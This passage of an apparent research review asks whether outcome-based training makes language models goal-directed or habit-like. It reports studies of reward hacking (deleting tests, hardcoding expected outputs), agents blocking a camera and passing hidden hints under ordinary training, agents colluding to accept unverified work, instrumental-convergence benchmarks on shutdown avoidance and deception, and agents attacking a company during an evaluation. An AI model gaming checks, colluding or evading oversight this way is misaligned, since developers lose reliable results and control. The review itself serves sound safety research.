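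Developers can build two systems deliberately. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, use a language model to control simulated people. A habit controller looks up actions that match the current situation, drawing on a collection of 571 everyday habits. A goal controller proposes actions and predicts their consequences. An arbiter then scores each action as

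$$U = w\,Q + (1-w)\,H$$

where $Q$ is how well the action serves the goal, $H$ is the strength of the habit and $w$ is the weight on the goal. Stress and tiredness lower $w$. Take a habitual action with $Q = 0.2$ and $H = 0.9$, and another action with $Q = 0.9$ and $H = 0$. When $w$ is 0.8, the goal-serving action wins by 0.72 to 0.34. When $w$ falls to 0.4, the habit wins by 0.62 to 0.36.

The argument from animals depends on this kind of shift in control, although the arbiter here responds to the simulated person's state of mind, not to reward contingency. Researchers can delete the habit controller to see what the agent would do without habits. In an ordinary language model, they would first have to find out whether a separate habit mechanism exists.

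The strongest evidence would be a double dissociation, as in the brain studies. Disabling one set of components should leave the model's familiar routines intact but stop it from changing course when the result loses its value. Disabling a different set should disrupt the routines but leave the model able to work out what to do from the goal. Researchers would need both results, because general damage to a network might affect planning first just because planning is harder. Bush and colleagues' edits are a step towards this, but they changed plans in a small game-playing agent and did not separate planning from habit.

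Experiments on people suggest a less invasive test. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites a study in which overloading people's working memory made their choices in the two-step task less like planning and more like model-free learning. Researchers could restrict how much a language model writes before it acts, or give it a distracting second task, and see whether it falls back on routines. If it did, that would only suggest separate mechanisms, since a single mechanism might also produce cruder behaviour under these limits.

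Another clue could be whether a model looks for information before it acts. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze, with food at the end of one arm and a cue at the bottom that shows which arm. An animal that doesn't represent its own uncertainty goes straight to an arm and is wrong half the time, while one that does checks the cue first. After about 20 trials with the food in the same place, the second animal becomes confident enough to stop checking, and a simple learned response can take over. A developer who tested a model only at that stage could miss its ability to check.

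Finding separate habit and goal mechanisms in a network wouldn't show that a loose link between action and reward shifts control to habit. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same task, one with a tight link and one with a loose link, until they performed equally well. They could then disable the goal-related components in each. If loose training had shifted control to habit, the loosely trained copy should lose less of its performance on the familiar task. Disabling its habit components instead would show whether it could still pursue the goal, as Bouton's rats could after something interrupted their routine.

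## How outcome-based training ties reward to results

The optimistic argument applies to real systems only if the link between action and reward is loose in much of AI training. Language models go through several kinds of training, and the link is much tighter in some than in others.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes three ways developers have rewarded models that have already learned to imitate text. Around 2022, they began to use preference models, networks that learn from human judgements to score whole responses. Then they began to base rewards on automatic checks, in which a program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the correct one or runs its code against tests. Most recently, they have rewarded agents, which use tools and act over many turns, for completing long tasks.

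| Kind of training | What earns reward | How much acting differently changes it | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Nothing; the update favours whatever the writer wrote next | Not at all | No reward; every token has its own correction |
| Preference model | A response that the preference model scores highly | A lot, but only through how good the response looks | At the end of a response of about 500 tokens |
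| Checked answers | A correct final answer | From zero to full reward | After about 500 tokens for easy problems, sometimes over 30,000 for hard ones |
| Long agent tasks | A final result that passes a check | From zero to full reward | After 10 to over 100 turns, often 100,000 tokens or more |

Only imitation training has the loose link between action and reward that the question assumes. The model predicts text that somebody has already written, and its predictions can't change that text. But imitation can teach a model to behave like the goal-pursuing people it reads about, so it doesn't reliably produce habit-like AI.

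A preference model makes reward depend on the response, but not on what happens afterwards. If someone follows bad medical advice and gets sicker, the score for that advice stays the same.

With checked answers and agent tasks, the result decides the reward. In a typical agent task described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers take a software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, give the agent a description of the bug, and run hidden tests when the agent has finished. The agent gets the reward only if the project passes the tests. This is a tight contingency as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

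The reward also comes very late. Zhang cites one set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on tasks like this. But delay is less of an obstacle here than for rats, because algorithms such as GRPO credit early actions as much as late ones.

### One token and the whole attempt

An optimist could reply that each of a model's actions is a single token rather than a whole attempt, and that most tokens make little difference to the score. A model that writes "so" instead of "therefore" will probably reach the same answer.

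*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to measure the link between action and reward. The method masks one token in a finished piece of reasoning and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. If the prediction barely changes, that token had almost no influence on the reward.

A few tokens seem to have most of the influence on the result of an attempt. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model checking whether two financial figures agree. The outcome depended on three choices, including whether a figure belonged to 2024 or 2023. Elsewhere, the next token was nearly certain and had minimal influence on the result. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the uncertain tokens "forking tokens" and finds that they are often words like "wait", "however" and "thus". *From Candidate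 Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) cites studies in which a single token could make the rest of an attempt more likely to fail.

The same training can therefore tie reward loosely to most tokens but tightly to the attempt as a whole. Under equal credit, dozens of good tool calls in Zhang's example get the same penalty as the one bad call before them.

### Why the whole attempt matters more

If each token had its own separate weights, the loose link would be a serious obstacle to learning. But a network uses the same weights for every token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, writes the log-probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum over its tokens:

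$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before token $t$. The update for an attempt is likewise a sum of token updates, all multiplied by the same reward minus a baseline. If a weight affects many tokens in a helpful way, its small pushes add up.

Suppose an attempt has 100 steps and is rewarded if it succeeds. At each step the model is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each careful step adds one percentage point to the chance of success. Any single step is therefore only very loosely linked to the reward. But being careful at every step, rather than careless at every step, raises the chance of reward from 0 to 100%.

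By the earlier formula, a weight that affects only one step gets an average push of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 per attempt. A weight that makes the model more careful at every step gets a hundred of these pushes, which add up to 0.25. The random variation in its push also grows, but only about tenfold. The model therefore needs about a hundredth as many attempts to learn that being careful helps in general as it needs to learn that being careful helps at a single step, such as step 37.

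Outcome-based training is good at reinforcing general tendencies that help throughout an attempt, such as being careful, noticing that a plan has failed, and trying a different one. The last two are much of what it takes to pursue a result.

In Perez and Dickinson's theory, an animal's goal-directed control depends on the correlation between lever pressing and reward over stretches of time, not on the chance that any one press is rewarded. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the relation between how it conducts an attempt and whether the attempt succeeds. An optimist who uses this theory to predict habit-like AI therefore can't easily base the argument on the loose link between single tokens and reward.

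However, a tight link at this level doesn't guarantee goal pursuit. If the bugs an agent has to fix are nearly identical, a fixed sequence of edits will pass the tests every time, and training will strengthen that sequence as readily as an ability to find new fixes. Much depends on how varied the tasks are, as it does in the choice between many routines and one general planner.

Outcome-based training also covers only one of the two criteria psychologists use for goal-directed action. The model practices finding what produces a correct answer, but because correct answers earn reward throughout training, it never practices giving up a result that has lost its value.

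The loose link between reward and individual tokens may not last. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for assigning credit more precisely within an attempt. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), for instance, splits a reward into parts and directs each part mainly to the tokens that decided it. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) does something similar for preference models, using the direction in which a change to each token would raise the score. Developers want these methods because they speed up learning, but the methods would also tie reward more closely to individual actions.

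### Instrumental goals during training

If a tight link makes models pursue goals, and pursuing goals leads to seeking power, models might show more interest in power as this kind of training goes on. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on checked answers.)

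They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts that He and colleagues introduced in 2025 to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals such as survival or resources. Comparing models from different developers can't answer that question well, because the models also differ in size, data and safety training. Testing one model at different stages of its training avoids most of this problem.

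The prompts cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying and several kinds of deception. In one, an AI is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks how it would handle them, including any steps people might not notice immediately. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the instrumental behaviour.

| Point in training | Responses judged instrumental |
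|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Checked answers, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Checked answers, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate of instrumental responses rose early in training on checked answers but ended below where it started. Compared with the model that had only imitated examples, the final model stopped giving instrumental responses to 13 prompts and started giving them to 3. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested that model only at the start and end of training.

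This is evidence against the simple view that tying reward more tightly to results steadily increases power-seeking. One reason, Alparslan and colleagues suggest, is that a model rewarded by a program that checks its maths answers has little direct incentive to gather resources or avoid shutdown. This may not be true of an agent that has a limited budget and weeks to finish a project.

The absolute rates are uncertain. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Models that have learned to reason at length might hit that limit before they reach a plan, which could make the final model look more harmless than it is. The test also measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may differ from what it would do in a real one.

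What the model writes also depends heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) added a short ending to the same benchmark's prompts that either encouraged or discouraged instrumental behaviour. In one 30-billion-parameter model, the rate of instrumental behaviour differed by 79 percentage points between the two endings. With the discouraging ending, "thinking" versions of the models had somewhat higher rates than ordinary ones (9.9% compared with 4.2% at the smaller size, and 4.2% compared with 2.8% at the larger), but the gap at the larger size is about one response. The prompt's large effect fits the suggestion in *Two Tales of AI Takeover* that assistants adopt goals because someone prompts them to.

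*SysAdmin* (2026) tested behaviour more directly by giving frontier models control of simulated computer systems and assigning them routine administrative work. A judge model flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks. The behaviour was easy to detect when the instructions explicitly told the models to pursue instrumental goals, so the low figure probably isn't due to a failure to detect it. The models' developers had used outcome-based training along with many other methods, so the result can't isolate the effect of a tight link between action and reward. It does suggest that such a link hasn't yet made power-seeking common in ordinary work.

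### Learning to beat the grader

There is stronger evidence that models learn to pursue the score when they can score well without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. In coding tasks, a model might delete a test, write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or make the program exit and report success before any test runs.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could cheat. They tested it on new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 3% of one set of these problems before the training and 38% afterwards.

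They repeated this with copies that had first learned a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. These copies also learned to cheat on the coding problems, and rewarding them for following the constitution during this training didn't reduce the cheating. But on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, quite unlike the coding problems, they cheated less than the original model did after the same training.

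Such cheating might come from a goal, like passing the tests, or from a routine, like copying expected outputs into the program when stuck. A routine can carry over to new problems that look enough like the old ones, so the rise to 38% doesn't show which it was. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could edit both a program and its tests, and found that some learned to exploit this from reward alone. Cheating became much more common when the earlier imitation stage included a few examples of it, and cheating that begins as imitation needn't involve any plan to deceive.

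In another experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, a tight contingency produced behaviour that looked much like a habit. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 updates, harmful answers to new requests in maths form had risen from 8% to 82%, while harmful answers to plain requests barely rose. The model often seemed to treat the request as a standard optimisation problem. The maths form had become a cue that controlled the behaviour, as psychologists expect of a habit, even though the reward depended strongly on what the model did. But a model that pursued reward as a goal would have learned the same distinction, because harmful answers were rewarded only when the request was in maths form.

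Some cheating takes more initiative. *Coding or Cheating?* concerns agents that try to recover the real fix from the environment instead of working it out. Developers usually build a bug-fixing task by copying a project's repository and resetting it to an earlier date, which can leave the later fix accessible to the agent. Finding that fix in an unfamiliar project may take several steps that depend on what the agent discovers, which makes a fixed routine a less natural explanation.

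Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the training tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gave a model about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values, then trained it on 103 coding problems with wrong tests. The model still developed broader misbehaviour.

Researchers built or kept the loopholes in these experiments on purpose, so the rates are a poor guide to how often commercial training rewards cheating. But Khursheed and colleagues suggest that conflict between a model's rules and its rewards could be one factor in recent incidents where deployed or internal models broke rules they knew. After OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand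 how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Right answers without the reasoning

Reward never matches the intended result perfectly. Hidden tests, for example, can pass a bad fix or fail a good one. But the experiments with corrupted grades showed that models can often learn despite many such errors.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't always make a model use its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small language models to reason in writing and then answer, rewarding only the answer. To test whether the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token and calculated how likely the model was to give the answer it gave after reasoning in full. If that answer was just as likely near the start as at the end, the rest of the reasoning had little effect.

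For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, the causal importance of the reasoning fell during training on 19 of 40 tasks. On 18 tasks, it ended close to zero. Yu and colleagues also gave a stronger model the written reasoning without the question and asked it for the answer. On 17 tasks, the reasoning became less adequate for working out the answer.

The researchers then trained copies of the model to answer directly, with no written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning scored low on both measures, these copies did about as well as the ones that reasoned, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned had an advantage of about 18 percentage points. In a geometry task, for example, training led the model to write out slopes and equations that it then used. In a task about rearranging grids of numbers, accuracy could improve while the written steps shrank to a vague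 plan.

This partly supports the optimist, because a tight link between reward and results can strengthen shortcuts where shortcuts are enough. The agent in Craftax may have got by on reflexes in a similar way. But a language model that doesn't use what it writes isn't necessarily acting out of habit. The Sokoban agent planned its moves without writing anything, and a language model might also do some of its planning internally.

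The shortcuts are also easy to discourage. On eight tasks where the model's reasoning had hardly mattered, Yu and colleagues had it imitate 64 worked examples from a stronger model before the reward stage. Its reasoning then became far more important during that stage, and its final accuracy was higher. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer also made the reasoning matter more, without a clear loss of accuracy. Developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning have good reason to use these methods, so they may end up training explicit reasoning into models that could have managed without it.

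### Removing the long-range link on purpose

If rewarding models for distant results teaches them to scheme for a high score, developers could deliberately cut the link between reward and those results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to do so.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus everything that follows. MONA replaces what follows with an overseer's opinion:

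$$\text{ordinary: } r_{\text{now}} + \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{later}}] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_{\text{now}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, but must not look at what actually happens. An agent can still learn to make long-term preparations if the overseer understands why they would help. It gets no extra reward for preparations that work for reasons the overseer can't see.

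Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, training agents on the same rewards with and without the long-range link:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on better tests that it never saw. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and much better on the hidden ones.
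- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. By design, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
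- A simple agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. The task ended when the camera saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. With MONA, it pushed in one.

These experiments come closer than the others here to isolating the effect of contingency because the rewards were the same. Agents learned multi-step cheating when an early action was tied to a later score, and removing that link prevented it. In the camera task, cheating also became more likely as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the agent's horizon step by step.

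Yet the agents trained with MONA didn't become habit-like. They wrote better code and still pushed the box into the hole. Their rewards still depended closely on their actions, though only within a single step, so MONA didn't loosen the link between action and reward in the way the optimistic argument requires.

The separation is also easy to undo. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on real outcomes by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and seeing how well it did. The agent learned to pass hints about nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent won't plan a longer deception for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

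MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert observers first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved of that move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems, where they expect monitoring to catch most cheating. They recommend studying it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. A company that adopted it before then would give up some of the results it trains agents to achieve.

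## Tests of outcome sensitivity in trained language models

MONA changes what a model learns during training. To test whether a finished model acts from habit, an experimenter has to change something relevant to its action and see whether the model still acts the same way. The experimenter can change the task, the reward, whether the action works, or how much its result is worth. Researchers have tried all four on language models, though mostly not to study habits.

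### Replacing the task

Suppose an agent is shopping online for someone who wants a blue shirt, and is about to click "blue". If the request changes to red but the page stays the same, an agent trying to meet the request should click "red".

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, built 458 cases like this from three text-based environments, in which agents do household chores, run simple science experiments or shop online. For each case, they stopped partway through a recorded attempt and replaced the task with one that made the next recorded action unsuitable, leaving the history and current observation unchanged. They then counted how often a model still took that action.

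They did this with seven open models before, during and after 800 steps of training to imitate recorded attempts. The table gives the share of responses that repeated the unsuitable action before and after training, for four of the models:

| Model | Chores | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
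| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Across the seven models, the share of responses that repeated the action rose in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment. Some of the rise could come from models learning the answer format, because the researchers counted unreadable responses as not repeating the action. But the share also rose in 20 of 21 between step 20 and step 800, after the models had some practice with the format.

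During training, the models' attention weights also shifted away from the task description and toward the current observation. These weights determine how much a network draws on each part of the earlier text as it writes. The shift is weak evidence by itself, because later parts of the text can also carry information about the task.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the surroundings often make the recorded action easy to predict. If someone has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, they will probably put the book on the shelf, and a model can learn to predict this without using information about the task. Imitation training does not penalise this shortcut as long as the prediction is right.

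This is some of the best evidence so far for the optimistic argument. Imitation training has the loose link between action and reward that the argument depends on, and here it made the model's behaviour less sensitive to the goal it was given.

However, training with rewards had a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO instead of imitation, the share of repeated actions rose from 1.4% to 12.6% for chores, from 0.5% to 2.6% for science and from 10.0% to 34.8% for shopping. The rise was smaller than with imitation for chores and science, but much larger for shopping. They tried this with only one model, and the two kinds of training differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the link between action and reward. But it gives little reason to think that a loose link made the models insensitive to outcomes.

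Old actions still became more common even when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

### Acting without a task

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model they tested, acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the chores environment, 36.7% in science and 94.6% in shopping. In the chores environment, it acted 99.7% of the time when its recent steps suggested an obvious next step, but 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose something, such as a destination.

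The models' written reasoning sometimes suggests that they are guessing at a goal from their own earlier behaviour and acting on the guess, although this looks like a situation triggering a routine. Qwen3.5-Plus was on a page selling curtains and had already selected grey. It noted that nobody had stated the user's goal, reasoned that grey must have been a requirement because otherwise it wouldn't have clicked on it, and bought the curtains. What it wrote may not be the real cause of what it did, but an observer who saw only the purchase couldn't tell whether the model was acting on a guessed goal or out of habit.

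Developers also have a practical reason to remove this kind of insensitivity, because it makes models worse at their tasks. This weakens the case for optimism that relies on models ignoring their tasks. Liu and colleagues added a penalty during imitation training that applies when a change of task affects the model's predictions less than it did at the start. Qwen3-8B then repeated old actions less often, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. A related change to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's success with unfamiliar chores from 46.7% to 59.4%.

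### Stopping the reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when a reward ends. Two agents each check a short program for bugs, exchange evidence, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the complete log of the other's work. But the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so the only way to follow the rules is to reject.

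The reward favors the opposite behavior. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was correct, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. In pairs that never received rewards, the two agents never both accepted. With rewards, many pairs learned to accept based on a short summary.

Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs for each of three models, at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time. He then resumed every history under several different conditions. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting unverified work:

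| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most agents carried on even though they had information that the reward had gone, like rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. But this persistence came from the agents' context, the record of earlier episodes that they could read, and not from their weights, which never changed during the experiment. Wiping the record ended the behaviour in every pair. So the experiment can't show that training by reward had built a habit into the network.

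The agents may also have kept a belief instead of a habit. They had seen many summaries turn out to be right, and could have concluded that a summary is good enough evidence. That conclusion doesn't become false when the points stop. Cahyono has three results that fit this explanation better than simple repetition:

- When he let the agents send complete logs and made one agent's work faulty, the other accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. An agent that accepted out of routine would have accepted much more of it.
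- He took histories from before the pairs had begun accepting, which consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they weren't just repeating what they had done before.
- In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, he limited the agents' memory to the last five episodes after silently stopping the reward. Both agents accepted in 6 of the next 25 episodes, and in none of the 25 after that. With full memory, the figure was 18 of 25 in both periods.

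In the memory test, the agents stopped accepting each other's work once the episodes in which accepting had earned points dropped out of memory, even though they could still remember accepting it in recent episodes. This result bears on Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory that repeating an action is enough to strengthen a habit.

It's also unclear whether stopping the points removed what the agents were pursuing. An agent pursuing accurate verdicts would have used the points to learn which evidence to trust, and would have had no reason to stop accepting good summaries when the points stopped. Removing the instruction to maximise reward made little difference to GPT-6-Luna, whose pairs still accepted in 59% of episodes. A fairer devaluation test would make accurate verdicts worthless.

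The effect of changing the reward seems to depend on how the change is made. An unexplained penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance left the acceptance rates at 66%, 100% and 98%. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, but the other two models still accepted in more than 80% of episodes. In a different kind of task, searching databases, GPT-6-Luna showed the behaviour in 1 of 25 episodes when told that the reward had stopped, compared with 12 of 25 when it wasn't told. That result comes from only five pairs, but it is a reason not to treat persistence as a fixed property of a model.

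### When the usual action stops working

A goal-directed animal also has to notice when an action no longer produces what it wants. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle about a locked chest. A key and a hammer lie next to the chest. Normally the key works on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing, but a few chests have changed so that only the hammer works. If the key fails, the agent sees only the word "nothing", which could mean bad luck or a changed chest.

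The right time to switch follows from probability theory. If a share $\nu$ of chests have changed, then after $k$ failures of the key the chance that this one has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu$ at 5%, the chance that the chest has changed is 21% after one failure. The key would then succeed with a probability of 0.79 × 0.8, or about 63%, so the agent should try it again. After a second failure, the chance of a change is 57%. The hammer would then succeed 57% of the time and the key only about 34%, so an agent with one try left should use the hammer.

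Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written games, so they knew exactly what the models had read. The player in these games didn't always make the better choice. It switched tools with a probability equal to $\pi(k)$, and the models learned to do the same. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for getting past the chest within a limited number of moves. The table shows how the models split their choices between the two tools:

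| Share of chests that change | Failures so far | Hammer, before rewards | Hammer, after rewards | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

The rewards made the models more likely to keep trying the key when that was the better option and more likely to drop it when it wasn't. This is roughly what one would expect if a tight link between action and reward makes behaviour sensitive to whether the action works. Because the key usually works, one might instead have expected the rewards to make the models more attached to it.

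### Switches that training never sees

The result changed when switching was rare in the games the models had learned from. In some versions, the player in most games switched only after the key had failed four times, which was too late to help. When the useful switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, most runs that compared small groups of attempts still learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training with rewards then made the models even less likely to switch, cutting the already small probability they gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

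The cause is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward, such as when every attempt at a changed chest uses the key and fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimated in advance how many groups in each run would include at least one attempt that switched and won. Across 400 runs, this number predicted well whether the model would learn to switch. It learned to switch in one in ten runs with about 10 expected successful groups, half of those with about 35, and nine in ten of those with about 80.

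This also explains why dividing the same number of attempts into larger groups made learning less likely. A run with groups of 256 attempts included only 400 problems. At 5%, about 20 of these involved a changed chest, so there would be at most about 20 successful groups, however many attempts each contained.

An optimist might see this as a new route to habit. Reward depended heavily on which tool the model used, but the model rarely tried the alternative, so it had little chance to learn this. Rats on interval schedules might be in a similar position if they press the lever so steadily that they never find out what happens when they slow down. The link between action and reward that matters would then be the one a learner experiences through the actions it tries, and that link could be loose even when the reward rule is strict.

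But this kind of stubbornness is easy to remove with more training. When the useful switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it after four to eight times the usual amount of training. Models that learned to switch also tended to learn a general rule. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 53 learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle tested, 138 for none, and only 19 for some of them. One run came to switch much more often for an obstacle on which it had never tried the alternative during training.

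These models had at most 85 million parameters, and their training covered only a few dozen obstacles and tools. A large language model is trained on text about people switching tools in a great many situations, so it may seldom start with such a low probability of switching. Some unusual changes of plan may still be so rare in a large model's output that training might have the same effect on them.

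### Offering outcomes that models prefer

If a model has goals, it might work harder when success brings about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them correctly predicted about 94% of the others.

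Each model then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents. The prompt described the work as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Three other models compared the texts without being shown the outcome in either prompt.

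| What differed between the prompts | Side counted as winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without strong encouragement to do well | Encouragement | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the models' essays. Urging the models to do well had a large effect, so they could write better essays and the judges could notice the improvement. The preferred outcomes still had no detectable effect when they were further from the alternative in a model's ranking, or when the models could reason before writing.

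The study is good evidence that a model may not work for the things it says it prefers. That is reassuring for people who worry about models secretly pursuing long-term aims, because it makes coherent stated preferences a poor sign of such aims. It isn't much evidence of habit, though. A rat in a devaluation experiment has learned that the lever produces pellets by pressing it, while these models had only read that a sponsor would pay for something. They might have treated the promise as part of a made-up scenario. And a model whose goal was to give the user a good essay would write the same essay whatever the sponsor had promised.

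The results for harmful outcomes show that consequences described in a prompt can sometimes change how well a model works. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models not to help with, and removed outright refusals before comparing the texts. The remaining texts were still worse. The models might have been holding back to prevent the harm, or the mention of harm might have triggered a reluctant writing style learned in safety training.

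### A devaluation test for machines

None of these experiments shows why the model carried on. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes narrowing down the reasons using two competing explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. One is that compulsive people have weak goal-directed control, perhaps because they don't know well enough which action leads to which outcome. The other is that their habits are too strong.

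The proposed experiment would train identical copies of an agent to give certain responses to certain cues, each earning a particular outcome. One copy would train briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenters would then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent so or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. Finally, they would test the agent without feedback. If it kept responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations would predict different results:

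| Explanation | After brief or long training | Does the agent know what each response earns? | If experimenters disable the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Carries on after both | Poorly | Still carries on |
| Excess habit | Carries on only after long training | Yes | Stops |

Schulz and Scheuber, who designed the experiment, argue that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is acting from habit or pursuing a goal, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. A language model's training data may also include descriptions of devaluation experiments, so the model could reproduce the textbook result without having anything like a habit.

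They suggest two checks for this. First, other language models would read a description of the experiment before it was run and predict the result. A correct prediction wouldn't count in favour of either explanation. Second, experimenters would describe the training history to a copy of the agent without that training. If the copy behaved the same way, the training might not have been the cause.

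The test in the last column of the table needs neither check. Disabling a pathway changes the network but not the text it reads, so the model can't be responding to a description of the change. This makes it the most informative test, but it works only if experimenters can find separate habit and goal mechanisms in the network, and nobody has shown that an ordinary language model has them.

The middle column also matters for the optimistic argument, because a loosely trained model might ignore devaluation only because it hasn't learned what its actions do. Garr and colleagues suspected this of some of their rats, which became goal-directed with more training. An AI company that relied on this insensitivity for safety could lose it by training the model longer.

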